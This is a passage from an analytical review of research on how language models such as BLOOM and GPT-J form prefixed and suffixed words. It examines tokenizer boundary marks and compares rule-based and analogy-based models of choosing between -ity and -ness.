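| unpluvial | `_un`, `pl`, `uv`, `ial` |
| un pluvial | `_un`, `_pluv`, `ial` |

*Unpluvial* shares only the token `ial` with its base, *pluvial*. The model cannot copy `_pluv` from the definition, so it has to spell the same letters with two other tokens. For a suffixed word, it can often copy the base's tokens and add the suffix. BERT has the same difficulty with prefixes, so Hofmann and colleagues put a hyphen after them.

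Some of BLOOM-7.1B's French errors fit this account well. It wrote *incgrandiose*, *in-onirique* and *in cognitive*, choosing the right prefix each time but failing to join it to the base. In the last case, the base keeps its word-initial form because of the unwanted space. Lerner and Yvon do not report how common such errors were compared with wrong affix choices.

The problem is milder for suffixed words. The tokenizer may cut *lightfastly* into `_light` and `fastly`, which again fails to keep the base, *lightfast*, intact. On average, the models copied the base's tokens in only 63% of cases when generating suffixed words. This helps explain why adding a space raised BLOOM-7.1B's French suffix score by 25 points, compared with 34 for prefixes.

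### The effect of the examples

The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 26.2% on prefixes and 56.0% on suffixes. With matching examples, BLOOM-7.1B scored 65.5% on French prefixes and 74.6% on suffixes, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 9 with the same tokenizer. Suffixes were ahead in only 15 of the 24 combinations, and Llama-2 did better on prefixes than on suffixes in all four datasets.

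Word order may account for part of the difference, though Lerner and Yvon do not discuss this. A model writes from left to right, so it must write *un-* before any of the base. For a suffixed word, it can copy the base first and choose the ending later. A model that tends to start by copying the base would therefore fail on prefixes but could still succeed on suffixes, even if no token carried a boundary mark. Matching examples would largely correct this tendency, because every answer in the prompt then begins with the prefix. Giving the models mixed examples with spaces would help separate the two explanations, but the study used spaces only with matching examples. The near-perfect scores should therefore be compared with 65.5%, not 26.2%.

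Lerner and Yvon see the sensitivity to examples as consistent with the finding of Hofmann and colleagues that language models generalise by analogy. The sensitivity is only weak evidence for analogy, because a model with separate rules for *un-* and *-ly* would also benefit from five matching examples, which make it obvious which rule the prompt requires.

### Linking the two forms of a token

The models write many prefixed words correctly, so they must somehow relate the two spellings of a base. Lerner and Yvon propose that the models learn similar vectors for the word-initial and word-internal forms of the same string, such as `_like` and `like`.

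To test this, they took every string that has both forms in a model's vocabulary. They compared the vector of the word-initial form with those of all word-internal tokens, and checked whether the closest one was its counterpart:

| Model | Counterpart closest | Pairs tested | Word-internal tokens to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 83.0% | 5,272 | 15,590 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 76.3% | 13,365 | 111,326 |
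| CroissantLLM | 71.9% | 3,771 | 14,296 |

The BLOOM figure covers only strings of unaccented Latin letters, and falls to 65.4% without that restriction. All these figures are far above chance, which is below 0.01%. The models have evidently learned that the two forms are related, although the tokenizer does not connect them.

Models also need a lot of text to learn the link. In CroissantLLM, the share rose from 55.2% after 300 billion tokens of training to 71.9% after 3 trillion. Lerner and Yvon point out that morphological segmentation would provide the same link without any training.

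It is less certain whether the link makes prefixation possible. Across the BLOOM models, the share of matched pairs correlates with accuracy on prefixed words (r = .639), but there are only four models, and the larger ones also tend to be better at suffixes, which should depend much less on this link. Across CroissantLLM's checkpoints, the correlation is weaker (r = .338). Controlling for suffix scores would show whether the link still predicts prefix scores. To test causation, one could replace each word-internal token's vector with that of its word-initial counterpart and check whether the model then writes more prefixed words correctly.

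The link also cannot help directly with a word like *unpluvial*, in which `_pluv` corresponds to two tokens. In such cases, the model needs information about the letters in `_pluv`. Lerner and Yvon cite earlier evidence that token vectors encode spelling, which would provide this information.

### Hidden knowledge or copying

The space had the largest effect on the smallest model, BLOOM-560M. With matching examples, the model wrote 5.5% of the French prefixed words correctly without a space and 97.0% with one. Scores with a space were between 94.7% and 99.9% across all models and datasets.

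The spaced task requires very little knowledge of derivation, so success on it is weak evidence that even small models can form negative adjectives and that the tokenizer hides this ability. After five examples that all consist of *un*, a space and the adjective from the definition, the model only has to write *un* and copy the adjective. It can do this without representing that *un-* is negative or which words accept it. A good control would be to replace *un* with a meaningless syllable, and a model could presumably do just as well.

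The result does show that the models could identify the pattern in the prompt and apply it to a new base, so their failures without the space must come largely from spelling the joined word. This limits their usefulness for coining words, but it concerns the written form of derivatives more than the choice or meaning of the affix. The unspaced task with matching examples is also a weak test of derivation, because its prompt supplies the affix too.

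Newer models may be better at relating different tokenizations of the same word. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into unusual tokens. With random segmentations, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. The models must have recognised many words from token sequences never seen in training.

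The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 behaved very differently, producing garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear" when Zheng and colleagues cut the prompt into single characters. Some of this text was still relevant to the prompt, so the models had extracted some of its meaning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that base models treat the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them, while instruction tuning trains a model to answer fluently whatever the style of the request.

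All the models in the definition experiment were base models, so its scores may underestimate what chat models of a similar size can do. However, Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens that a model reads, whereas the difficulty with prefixes arises when it writes, so the two experiments test different abilities. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also found that robustness to such changes differs greatly between languages, models and tasks, and concluded that it is not simply a by-product of a stronger model. Repeating the definition task with current chat models, in English and French, would be more informative than extrapolating from either result.

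### Tokenizers that treat spaces differently

If the boundary mark causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to remove it. *Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* tried this in 2022 by making every space a separate token. BERT's standard tokenizer gives *beat* the number 3786 in *beatable* and 19442 in *unbeatable*, so the model receives two unrelated symbols. When spaces are separate tokens, *beat* is the same token in both words.

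The change also improved how words were split. Standard BPE split *unaccessible* into `_un`, `ac`, `cess` and `ible`, while the modified version produced `un` and `accessible`. The study scored the splits against a database of English words with known parts. It also tested Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and repeatedly removes the least useful tokens.

| Tokenizer | F1, prefixed words | F1, suffixed words |
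|---|---|---|
| BPE | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| BPE, separate spaces | 55.4 | 49.8 |
| Unigram | 63.6 | 60.5 |
| Unigram, separate spaces | 67.4 | 53.9 |

Better word splits did not always produce a better model. The researchers pretrained a new RoBERTa with each tokenizer and fine-tuned it on the two topic datasets from the DelBERT study. The best modified Unigram version gained about one point on each dataset, while BPE gained almost nothing, even though its prefix splits had improved much more.

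The best versions also deleted the space tokens from the model's input. Keeping them lengthened English Wikipedia from 3.7 to 5.9 billion tokens under BPE and lowered scores on a general language benchmark. Deleting them is acceptable for classification, but a model that generates text has to mark where words end.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues confirmed that models which only read text don't need this information. They pretrained 35 models in English and Finnish, with up to 370 million parameters. Removing the boundary marks from WordPiece improved the classification of complex English words, and restoring the information in other ways brought no substantial benefit. They did not test whether the models could generate words like *unpluvial*.

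In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) offer a solution that also works for generation. They place a marker on both sides of every word, and two adjacent markers stand for a space. A whole word then has the same form whether it follows a space, a quotation mark or nothing. In ordinary vocabularies for six languages, 18% to 39% of entries had a duplicate that differed only by a leading space. The new scheme removed all of these duplicates.

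Land and Meister cite *Say Anything but This* (2026), which had models rewrite words and traced some of the models' failures to such duplicate entries. In Land and Meister's own experiments with models of 298 million parameters, the markers improved the prediction of English and Russian text by less than 2% and made no significant difference in Korean.

The scheme does not solve the problem with prefixes, because parts of words still have different forms in different positions. In principle it could even extend the problem to suffixes. The table shows what would happen to Lerner and Yvon's example *tiktok* if every cut fell in the right place:

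| Position of the mark | Base | With prefix | With suffix | Base token reused in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of word (standard) | `_tiktok` | `_un`, `tiktok` | `_tiktok`, `er` | suffixed word |
| end of word | `tiktok_` | `un`, `tiktok_` | `tiktok`, `er_` | prefixed word |
| both (Land and Meister) | `_tiktok_` | `_un`, `tiktok_` | `_tiktok`, `er_` | neither |
| none | `tiktok` | `un`, `tiktok` | `tiktok`, `er` | both |

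Land and Meister did not test derivation, so it is unclear how much this would matter in practice. They also see an advantage in giving parts of words different forms depending on their position, since *ing* often means something different at the end of a word than in the middle. Their design drew on attempts to reverse-engineer the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude models, so some current models may not follow the standard convention.

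The alternative is to train a model with morphological segmentation from the start. If such a model improves, though, the correct boundaries may not be the reason. Antall and Saha (2026) tested whether they are in *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?*, using Tagalog, where some affixes go inside the word. *Sulat* ("write") becomes *sumulat* ("wrote"), and BPE cannot recover *sulat* as one token because its letters are no longer adjacent. Their tokenizer outputs the root followed by a token for the infix *um* and its position.

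This improved translation over a matched BPE tokenizer by 0.84, 1.49 and 3.40 points at three levels of granularity, measured with chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference translation. Antall and Saha then cut the same words in the wrong places, but always cut a given word in the same way. For instance, they removed the wrong string from *sumulat*, leaving *smulat*. At the two levels where they tested this control, it did about as well as the correct analysis, with differences smaller than the variation between training runs.

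The models had fewer than two million parameters and translated very poorly, so a benefit from correct boundaries could easily have gone undetected. In a separate name-recognition task, wrong boundaries did lower the score by .023, although correct ones were no better than BPE. Experiments on derivation could also use wrong boundaries as a control, comparing *un pluvial* with a consistent but meaningless division such as *unp luvial*.

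## Testing rules against analogy with models fitted to the training data

A language model that writes a suitable new derivative may have applied a rule or drawn an analogy, and the experiments described so far do not show which. Hofmann and colleagues tested this most directly in a 2025 *PNAS* study of *-ity* and *-ness*. They trained two simple computer programs, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy, on words from GPT-J's training text. They then compared each program's choices for invented adjectives with GPT-J's. If one program consistently predicts GPT-J's choices better, GPT-J may well generalise in a similar way.

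Only adjective classes that take both *-ity* and *-ness* can distinguish the two programs. Adjectives in *-ish* are no use, because the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, contains 1,502 nouns formed from them with *-ness* and none with *-ity*. Adjectives in *-ive* are more useful, with 4,508 nouns in *-ity* and 2,438 in *-ness*. Adjectives in *-ous* also take both suffixes but form more nouns with *-ness* (2,450) than with *-ity* (1,372).

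Both programs learned from the adjectives in *-able*, *-ish*, *-ive* and *-ous* that have a noun in *-ity* or *-ness* in the Pile. The test items were the 50 invented adjectives for each ending, and GPT-J's choice was the noun it gave the higher probability. Some of the 12 prompts are instructions, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and others contain only the adjective and a punctuation mark or an arrow. Four, including "Noun:", leave out the adjective, so GPT-J rates two possible nouns without being given the adjective on its own.

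### A program that learns rules

The rule-based program is the Minimal Generalization Learner (MGL), which Albright and Hayes (2002), in *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization*, developed for English verbs. It learns from pairs of related words in phonetic transcription:

1. Turn each pair into a rule for that word alone. *Miss* and *missed* give "add the sound *t* after *miss*".
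2. Compare two rules that make the same change, and keep the sounds that they share next to the change. Where the sounds first differ, keep only the features they have in common, such as being a vowel. Replace anything further away with a variable that matches any sounds.
3. Repeat this with all the rules, including the new ones, and keep both the narrow and the broad results.

*Miss* and *press* together give a rule that adds *t* after a certain kind of vowel followed by *s*. Similarly, *active*/*activity* and *relative*/*relativity* share little beyond their last syllable, so they would give a rule like "add *-ity* after *-tive*". The generalisation is minimal because each step removes only as much detail as is needed to cover both words.

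The program then scores its rules. A rule's scope is the number of training words that fit its description, and its hits are the words for which it produces the right form. Its reliability is the number of hits divided by the scope. But a rule that is right 990 times out of 1,000 deserves more trust than one that is right 5 times out of 5, so the program replaces reliability with a cautious estimate of it:

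p* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z √(p*(1 − p*) / scope)

A higher z lowers the estimate. At the program's default setting, a 75% confidence limit, the rule with 5 hits out of 5 has a confidence of about .83, and the rule with 990 out of 1,000 has one of about .99.

For a new word, the program finds the applicable rule with the highest confidence for each possible change. In a choice between *-ity* and *-ness*, it picks the suffix whose rule has the higher confidence, and the other rules have no influence.

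### A program that works by analogy

The analogical program is the Generalized Context Model (GCM), which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky devised in the 1980s to explain how people sort things into categories. It has no rules. It stores all the training words and compares each new word with them. Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological convergence as on-line lexical analogy*, set out the mathematics of a version for word forms. The distance d between two words is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by inserting, deleting or replacing sounds, where replacing a sound with a similar one costs less. The program converts distance into similarity:

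η(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j) / s)

The support that a new adjective i gives to a suffix is the summed similarity of the stored adjectives that take this suffix, as a share of the total:

support(i, *-ness*) = Σ η(i, j) over adjectives with *-ness* / Σ η(i, k) over all stored adjectives

The program chooses the suffix with more support. The setting s determines how much the closest words count. If one stored word is at a distance of 0.5 and many others are at a distance of 2, the close word has as much influence as 43 of the distant ones when s is 0.4, and as much as 5 when s is 0.9. Rácz and colleagues used 0.9 because it fitted their data best, and they note that Albright and Hayes (2003) used 0.4 in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*. For the GPT-J study, Hofmann and colleagues followed earlier work but gave no value for s in the article itself. A different value could change some of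 the program's choices.

The two programs can score the same verb quite differently. In the study by Rácz and colleagues, the past tense of the invented verb *splive* could be *splived* or *splove*. The MGL has a regular rule for verbs ending in sounds like *f*, *s* and *v*, which is right for 698 of 712 verbs. Its best irregular rule is right for three verbs (*drive*, *strive* and *dive*) and wrong for five, such as *arrive*. The MGL weighs the two rules against each other and gives *splived* a score of .73. The GCM gives it only .57, because *splive* sounds much like *strive* and *drive*. People chose *splived* 42% of the time.

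Hofmann and colleagues trained each program once on types and once on tokens. In the token-based version, a noun that appears 1,500 times in the Pile has 1,500 times the weight of a noun that appears once. This weighting can reverse a tendency found among types. Adjectives in *-ous* have more distinct nouns in *-ness* than in *-ity*, but the *-ity* nouns occur more than twice as often on average (5,453 times against 2,420) because a few of them are extremely common.

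### How each program treats "pepulative"

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with the invented adjective *pepulative*:

| Model | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MGL, types or tokens | *pepulativity* | "*-ity* after *-tive*" is the most confident rule that applies |
| GCM, types | *pepulativity* | more of the similar adjectives take *-ity* |
| GCM, tokens | *pepulativeness* | some of the closest adjectives have very frequent nouns in *-ness* |
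| GPT-J | *pepulativeness* | unknown |

Adjectives in *-lative* form 88 nouns in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But *manipulative* is especially close to *pepulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for *manipulativity*. Only the token-based GCM gives the occurrences of *manipulativeness* enough weight to choose *-ness*.

The MGL cannot follow a single close neighbour in this way, because it needs at least two words to form a general rule. Albright and Hayes saw that as an advantage. In their 2003 study of how people form past tenses, one of their main objections to the GCM was that it favoured implausible forms because of a single, very similar verb. This reliance on single words made the GCM a poor model of English speakers in that study, but it lets the GCM predict GPT-J here.

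One example cannot show that GPT-J relied on *manipulativeness*. It might have learned a narrow rule from several words, namely that *-ness* often follows *-ulative*. Retraining a model on data without *manipulativeness* and testing *pepulative* again would provide much better evidence. Wei and colleagues used this method for subject-verb agreement.

### Which program comes closer to GPT-J

The main result is the share of invented adjectives for which each program made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the 12 prompts:

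| Ending | MGL, types | MGL, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| *-ish* | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| *-ive* | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| *-ous* | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

The programs tie on *-able* and *-ish*, as expected, because all four versions always choose *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*. Their match with GPT-J on these suffixes is therefore also the rate at which GPT-J made the regular choice. After *-ish* it deviated only twice, with *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, both under the same prompt. Hofmann and colleagues describe its behaviour on *-able* as regular too, but a match of .893 means that it chose *-ness* about one time in nine. Neither program predicts any of these irregular choices, so their tied scores on *-able* include the same errors.

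The rule-based and analogical programs agreed on only 54% of the adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous*, so one could match GPT-J much better than the other. The token-based GCM matched GPT-J best on both endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that analogy best explains GPT-J's behaviour on variable patterns, and that rules cannot account for all the nouns it forms.

The margins are small, however. On *-ive*, token-based analogy beats token-based rules by .688 to .662, a difference of about one adjective in 50, which is not statistically significant. On *-ous*, it leads by .703 to .613, or between four and five adjectives. But type-based rules did better on this ending, at .657, which reduces the lead to about two adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues mark this difference as significant at the 5% level. The strength of that evidence depends on how their test treats the 12 prompts, since 12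 answers about the same adjective are not independent.

The type-based GCM complicates the conclusion further, because it has the lowest match on both endings. Rules predict GPT-J better than analogy does when each word counts once, but analogy predicts it better when every occurrence counts. The result therefore supports analogy specifically when it is weighted by frequency. This weighting is plausible for GPT-J, which was trained on running text rather than a list of distinct words. But the way of counting seems to matter as much as the choice between rules and analogy.

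Even the best program fails to predict about 30% of GPT-J's choices. Some of these are unpredictable in principle, because each program gives one answer per adjective while GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt. Reporting how often GPT-J gives the same answer across prompts would show how close .70 is to the best possible score.

The programs also differ in how they combine evidence. The MGL bases each prediction on a single rule, while the GCM adds up the influence of all the stored words. A rule-based program that combined many narrow rules might make much the same predictions as the GCM. The GCM's better fit may therefore mean only that GPT-J combines many sources of evidence, as one would expect of a neural network. In 2002 Albright and Hayes had also tried another analogical model, by the linguist Royal Skousen, but could not get it to fit their data well.

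### Choices for real words

The result for invented adjectives is compatible with a dual-mechanism account, in which GPT-J uses analogy for variable endings like *-ive* and rules for regular ones like *-ish*. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues used real words. Analogy requires stored examples, so they first checked how well GPT-J had learned the nouns in its training text, the Pile. They added six endings, for a total of ten, and tested all 48,995 adjectives in the Pile that have one of these endings and a corresponding noun in *-ity* or *-ness*. An answer counted as correct if GPT-J preferred the noun that is more frequent in the Pile.

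GPT-J's preference matched its training corpus, the Pile, for 89.5% of the adjectives. Across the ten endings, the share of adjectives for which it preferred *-ness* was almost perfectly correlated with the share in the Pile (r = .995). Hofmann and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-J stores many individual nouns.

A simple baseline puts the 89.5% in perspective. Suppose a program stored no nouns at all and always chose the usual suffix for each ending. The published counts do not determine exactly how often it would match the corpus, because some adjectives have both nouns. But they do set a minimum. In the worst case, every adjective with the rarer kind of noun also has the usual kind and prefers the rarer one, which gives

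minimum match = 1 − (nouns with the rarer suffix / nouns with the usual suffix)

The last column of this table is calculated in this way and does not come from the study:

| Ending | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | GPT-J's match with the corpus | Always choosing the usual suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-less* | 3 | 2,020 | .999 | at least .999 |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | .995 | 1.000 |
| *-ing* | 2 | 1,600 | .989 | at least .999 |
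| *-ed* | 62 | 4,786 | .986 | at least .987 |
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | .896 | at least .907 |
| *-ar* | 2,433 | 214 | .896 | at least .912 |
| *-al* | 9,133 | 1,011 | .884 | at least .889 |
| *-ic* | 6,215 | 617 | .867 | at least .901 |
| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | .842 | unclear |
| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | .788 | unclear |

A program with one rule per ending would match the corpus at least as well as GPT-J does on the eight regular endings, and its results would correlate strongly with the corpus across all ten endings. High scores on these endings are therefore no evidence that GPT-J has stored the nouns.

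The evidence for storage comes from *-ive* and *-ous*. Hofmann and colleagues describe these endings as having only a slight tendency towards one suffix, so the ending alone is a poor guide, but GPT-J is still correct about 80% of the time. It must be using more specific information, which could be the noun itself or the nouns of similar adjectives. Running the GCM on the same real adjectives, each time with the correct noun removed from its memory, would show how accurate analogy can be without the stored answer.

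Evidence that GPT-J stores nouns would not show how it forms new ones either. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that a model might memorise examples and still generalise only by rule. They try to rule this out with a second analysis of real words, based on frequency.

### Frequency and confidence

In many rule-based theories, speakers store only what they cannot predict. The mental lexicon contains *rotate* but not *rotated*, because the past tense follows from a rule. If *rotated* is not stored, its frequency cannot be stored either, so how often a speaker has met the word should make no difference.

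To apply this to GPT-J, Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives with only one of the two possible nouns in the Pile, such as an adjective in *-ish* with a noun in *-ness* and none in *-ity*. They measured how strongly GPT-J preferred the real noun:

confidence = log P(attested noun | prompt) − log P(unattested noun | prompt)

They calculated the percentage by which GPT-J's confidence was higher for nouns that occur more than 100 times in the Pile than for nouns that occur 1 to 10 times. They expected no increase for any ending that GPT-J handles by rule.

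In the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues describe two kinds of rule. A default rule might add *-ness* to any adjective. Nouns in *-ity* would then be memorised exceptions, which could show frequency effects without contradicting the theory. Narrower rules might add *-ness* after *-ed*, *-ing*, *-ish* and *-less*, and *-ity* after *-able*, *-al*, *-ar* and *-ic*. The MGL learned versions of all these rules from the Pile. The four endings that take *-ness* are the most important for the test, because their nouns would come from a rule under both the default rule and the narrower ones.

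GPT-J's confidence was higher for frequent nouns, and this held for all ten endings and all 12 prompts. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use rules for any of the endings.

They also found that frequency made the least difference where GPT-J was already confident about rare nouns, as with *-ish*. Their explanation is that nearly all the neighbours of an adjective in *-ish* take *-ness*, so GPT-J can be sure of the answer even if it barely remembers the noun. An adjective in *-ive* has neighbours of both kinds, which makes a strong memory of the noun itself more valuable. To test this, they measured how mixed each ending is by its entropy,

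H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of adjectives that prefer *-ness*. H is 0 if all the adjectives prefer the same suffix and 1 if they are evenly divided. Entropy accounted for 75% of the variation in the frequency effect (r² = .75).

### What a frequency effect can exclude

The frequency effect is evidence against rules whose outputs are never stored, but GPT-J was unlikely to work that way in the first place. Training raises the probability of the words in its training text, whether or not a rule could have produced them, and doesn't erase a regular noun once a rule is available. We should expect some frequency effect in any language model that memorises part of the text it was trained on.

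A system with both a rule and a memory would show the same effect. Suppose that its confidence in a noun is

confidence = r + m(f)

where r comes from a rule and is the same for all adjectives with a given ending, and m(f) comes from memory and grows with the noun's frequency f. Frequent nouns then get higher confidence than rare ones, however strict the rule is. For an invented adjective f is zero, and the rule alone decides. This system generalises entirely by rule, and yet it would fail the test.

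The same system would also reproduce the difference between endings, because the study measures the increase as a percentage. Suppose the rule contributes 4 to confidence for *-ish* and 1 for *-ive*, and memory adds nothing for a rare noun and 1 for a frequent one. Confidence then rises from 4 to 5 for *-ish*, an increase of 25%, and from 1 to 2 for *-ive*, an increase of 100%. Frequency seems to matter four times as much for *-ive*, although memory contributes the same amount to both. A rule would probably be weaker for a more mixed ending, so the system would also produce a correlation with entropy. This doesn't show that GPT-J works this way, but the pattern is only weak evidence for analogy. The absolute increases would be more informative.

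The effect of a noun's frequency may also be confounded with that of its base. Common nouns tend to have common bases, and GPT-J's predictions may be more confident for adjectives that are common in its training data. In a corpus as large as the Pile, some of the words that occur only a few times are also probably misspellings or coinages in odd contexts. Comparing rare and frequent nouns whose bases are equally common would control for the frequency of the base.

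Research on people also suggests that storage and rules are compatible. Rácz and colleagues cite evidence that people process frequent regular past tenses faster than less frequent ones, which suggests that speakers store regular forms too. They still conclude from their own experiment that speakers use both rules and analogy. Janet Pierrehumbert co-wrote both that study and the GPT-J study.

Invented adjectives would test the regular endings more fairly, because a model cannot have stored their nouns. If GPT-J has a rule for *-ish*, it should give *-ness* about the same probability for all invented adjectives in *-ish*. If it uses analogy, it should give *-ness* a higher probability when an adjective closely resembles common words like *selfish*. Hofmann and colleagues already have the necessary probabilities for 50 such adjectives.

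GPT-J's two errors after *-ish* are *turgeishity* and *prienishity*. The Pile contains no noun in *-ishity*, and neither program ever produces one. The preprint attributes the errors to the first part of the adjective, which still has some influence on GPT-J even though it is irrelevant to the choice of suffix. A strict rule would not depend on that part. However, these are 2 choices out of 600, and there are other possible explanations, such as how the tokenizer splits the words.

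### What the same programs show about people

Linguists have used the MGL and the GCM on English past tenses for over twenty years, and the results have varied. Albright and Hayes found in 2003 that many weighted rules predicted people's judgements of invented verbs better than analogy did.

Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2014), in *Rules, Analogy, and Social Factors codetermine past-tense formation patterns in English*, came to a different conclusion. They asked 111 people to choose between regular and irregular past tenses for 316 invented verbs. The GCM's predictions had a rank correlation of .50 with people's choices, compared with .39 for the MGL's. But which model did better depended on the kind of verb. The MGL did better on verbs that might follow *drive*/*drove* (.64 against .37) and worse on those that might follow *keep*/*kept* (.18 against .52).

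In the 2020 study, the two programs were almost equally good at predicting people's initial choices. Participants then played a word game with a computer partner that had its own preferences for regular or irregular forms, and their choices shifted towards the partner's. When the researchers added the partner's verbs to the programs' training words, the GCM predicted the new choices much better, but the MGL hardly improved. The participants seem to have drawn quick analogies with the verbs they had just seen, while any rules they were using changed little.

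So the same two programs have supported rules, analogy and a mixture of both, depending on the verbs, the task and the settings. A lead of a few adjectives on two endings is therefore not decisive. Rácz and colleagues also used a better method of comparison. They compared the programs' accuracy, then used regression to test whether each program predicted choices that the other did not. In both studies, each did. Hofmann and colleagues only report which program matches GPT-J best. If GPT-J used both rules and analogy, this method would favour whichever had the greater influence. A regression on the existing data could reveal a mixture.

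### One model and two suffixes

All the evidence about mechanisms comes from GPT-J, a model from 2021, and from the choice between *-ity* and *-ness*. Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the invented adjectives, and its answers again fitted the token-based programs better, but they could not train the programs on GPT-4's undisclosed training text. Other parts of derivation may work differently. For example, *un-* rarely competes with an equally common prefix. A forced choice between two suffixes also cannot show whether a model would form the noun at all.

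A University of Oxford press release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, extends the conclusion to ChatGPT in its headline, although the experiment used GPT-J. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025), which argues that researchers rely too much on rules when they evaluate language models, cites the study to support the claim that generalisation in natural language does not require algebraic rules. That claim is more cautious than saying that GPT-J has no rules, and the evidence supports it better. A program without any rules predicted GPT-J's choices at least as well as one with rules.

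A search in December 2026 found no published reply to the study and no replication with another model. Two studies from 2026 address related questions in other parts of language. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) examined phrases made of a verb and *up* in OLMo and three smaller models trained on a common dataset. In frequent phrases, the models' representation of *up* differed more from its representation elsewhere, as one would expect if they stored these phrases partly as units. Frequency had a consistent effect across the models, but the predictability of *up* after the verb did not. This suggests that frequency-dependent storage is not peculiar to GPT-J. But the study concerns familiar phrases, so, like the frequency analysis of real nouns, it does not show how the models form new combinations.

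*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tested generalisation by checking whether people and language models that had met an invented verb, such as *blorked*, in an active sentence would also accept it in the passive. People almost always did, as would be expected if they had a general rule. Some models did too, but only when the context made it easiest to draw an analogy with the meaning of a real verb like *drink*. This is consistent with the view that language models depend on analogy, but the analogy here is based on meaning, whereas the GCM in the GPT-J study compares only sounds.

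Repeating the *-ity* and *-ness* experiment on other models would be fairly easy. The Pythia models were also trained on the Pile, so researchers could reuse the trained programs and the invented adjectives unchanged. The results would show whether the token-based GCM keeps its small lead. Comparing Pythia's sizes and checkpoints would also show whether larger models or longer training bring a model's choices closer to what a rule would predict.

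## Comparing models' choices for invented words with those of speakers

GPT-J's choices between *-ity* and *-ness* resemble those of a program that draws analogies and gives frequent words more weight. Speakers may also draw analogies but choose different nouns. To compare their choices with a model's, researchers give both the same invented words. Tests of this kind were first designed for children.

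### The wug test and its derived words

Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, showed children a picture of a birdlike animal and told them, "This is a wug." The picture also showed two of the animals, and the children had to complete the sentence "There are two ___." Berko reasoned that a child who forms the plural *gutches* from the invented noun *gutch* must know how to form plurals, whereas a child may have memorised a real plural such as *witches*.

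Most of the 27 picture cards tested inflection. Three also asked for new words, and Berko put the same questions to 12 adults, all college graduates:

| Question | Adults | Children aged four to seven |
|---|---|---|
| a man whose job is to *zib* | all said *zibber* | 11% said *zibber*, 11% *zibbingman*, 5% *zibman* |
| a dog covered with *quirks* | all said *quirky* | 64% said *quirk dog*, none used a suffix |
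| a very tiny *wug* | 50% said *wuglet*, others *wuggie*, *wugette*, *wugling* or *little wug* | 52% said *baby wug* or similar, none used a suffix |
| a house that a *wug* lives in | 58% said *wughouse*, others *wuggery*, *wugshouse* or *wughut* | 18% of first graders said *wughouse*, none used a suffix |

For inflection, Berko counted a child's answer as correct if adults gave it too. Both *heafs* and *heaves* were acceptable plurals of *heaf*, because adults used both. The same method would work for *zibber*, but there is no single right word for a tiny wug. A child who said *wugling* would have agreed with only a minority of adults. The choice between *-ity* and *-ness* raises the same difficulty.

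### Twenty-two speakers and 200 adjectives

For the *PNAS* study, Hofmann and colleagues recruited native English speakers from a university community, and 22 completed the survey. Each speaker saw 100 of the 200 invented adjectives and chose between a noun in *-ity* and a noun in *-ness* for each one. Eleven people therefore judged each adjective, so there was always a majority. The table gives the share of adjectives for which each program or model matched the majority's choice. The MGL program learns rules, and the GCM program works by analogy.

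| Program or model | *-ish* | *-able* | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCM, types | 1.000 | 1.000 | .760 | .640 |
| MGL, types | 1.000 | 1.000 | .720 | .560 |
| GCM, tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 | .700 | .520 |
| MGL, tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 | .680 | .520 |
| GPT-J | .997 | .893 | .632 | .503 |
| GPT-4 | 1.000 | .960 | .440 | .400 |

GPT-4 agreed with speakers more often than GPT-J on the regular endings and less often on the variable ones. On the 100 adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, the type-based GCM matched the speakers' majority choice 70 times, GPT-J about 57 times and GPT-4 42 times. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 generalises even less like a person than GPT-J does, although it is larger and more capable.

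The comparison between the two models is not quite fair, because GPT-J's scores come from its probabilities and GPT-4's come from its answers to direct questions. This difference in method may explain some of GPT-4's disadvantage, and testing one open model both ways would show how much.

The samples are also small. With 50 adjectives per ending, a score near .6 has a margin of error of about 14 points. The type-based GCM outscores the type-based MGL by two adjectives in *-ive* and four in *-ous*.

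### How often the speakers agreed with each other

A more basic problem is that the speakers hardly agreed among themselves on the variable endings. In the supplement to the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues report their agreement as Gwet's AC1, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

AC1 = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

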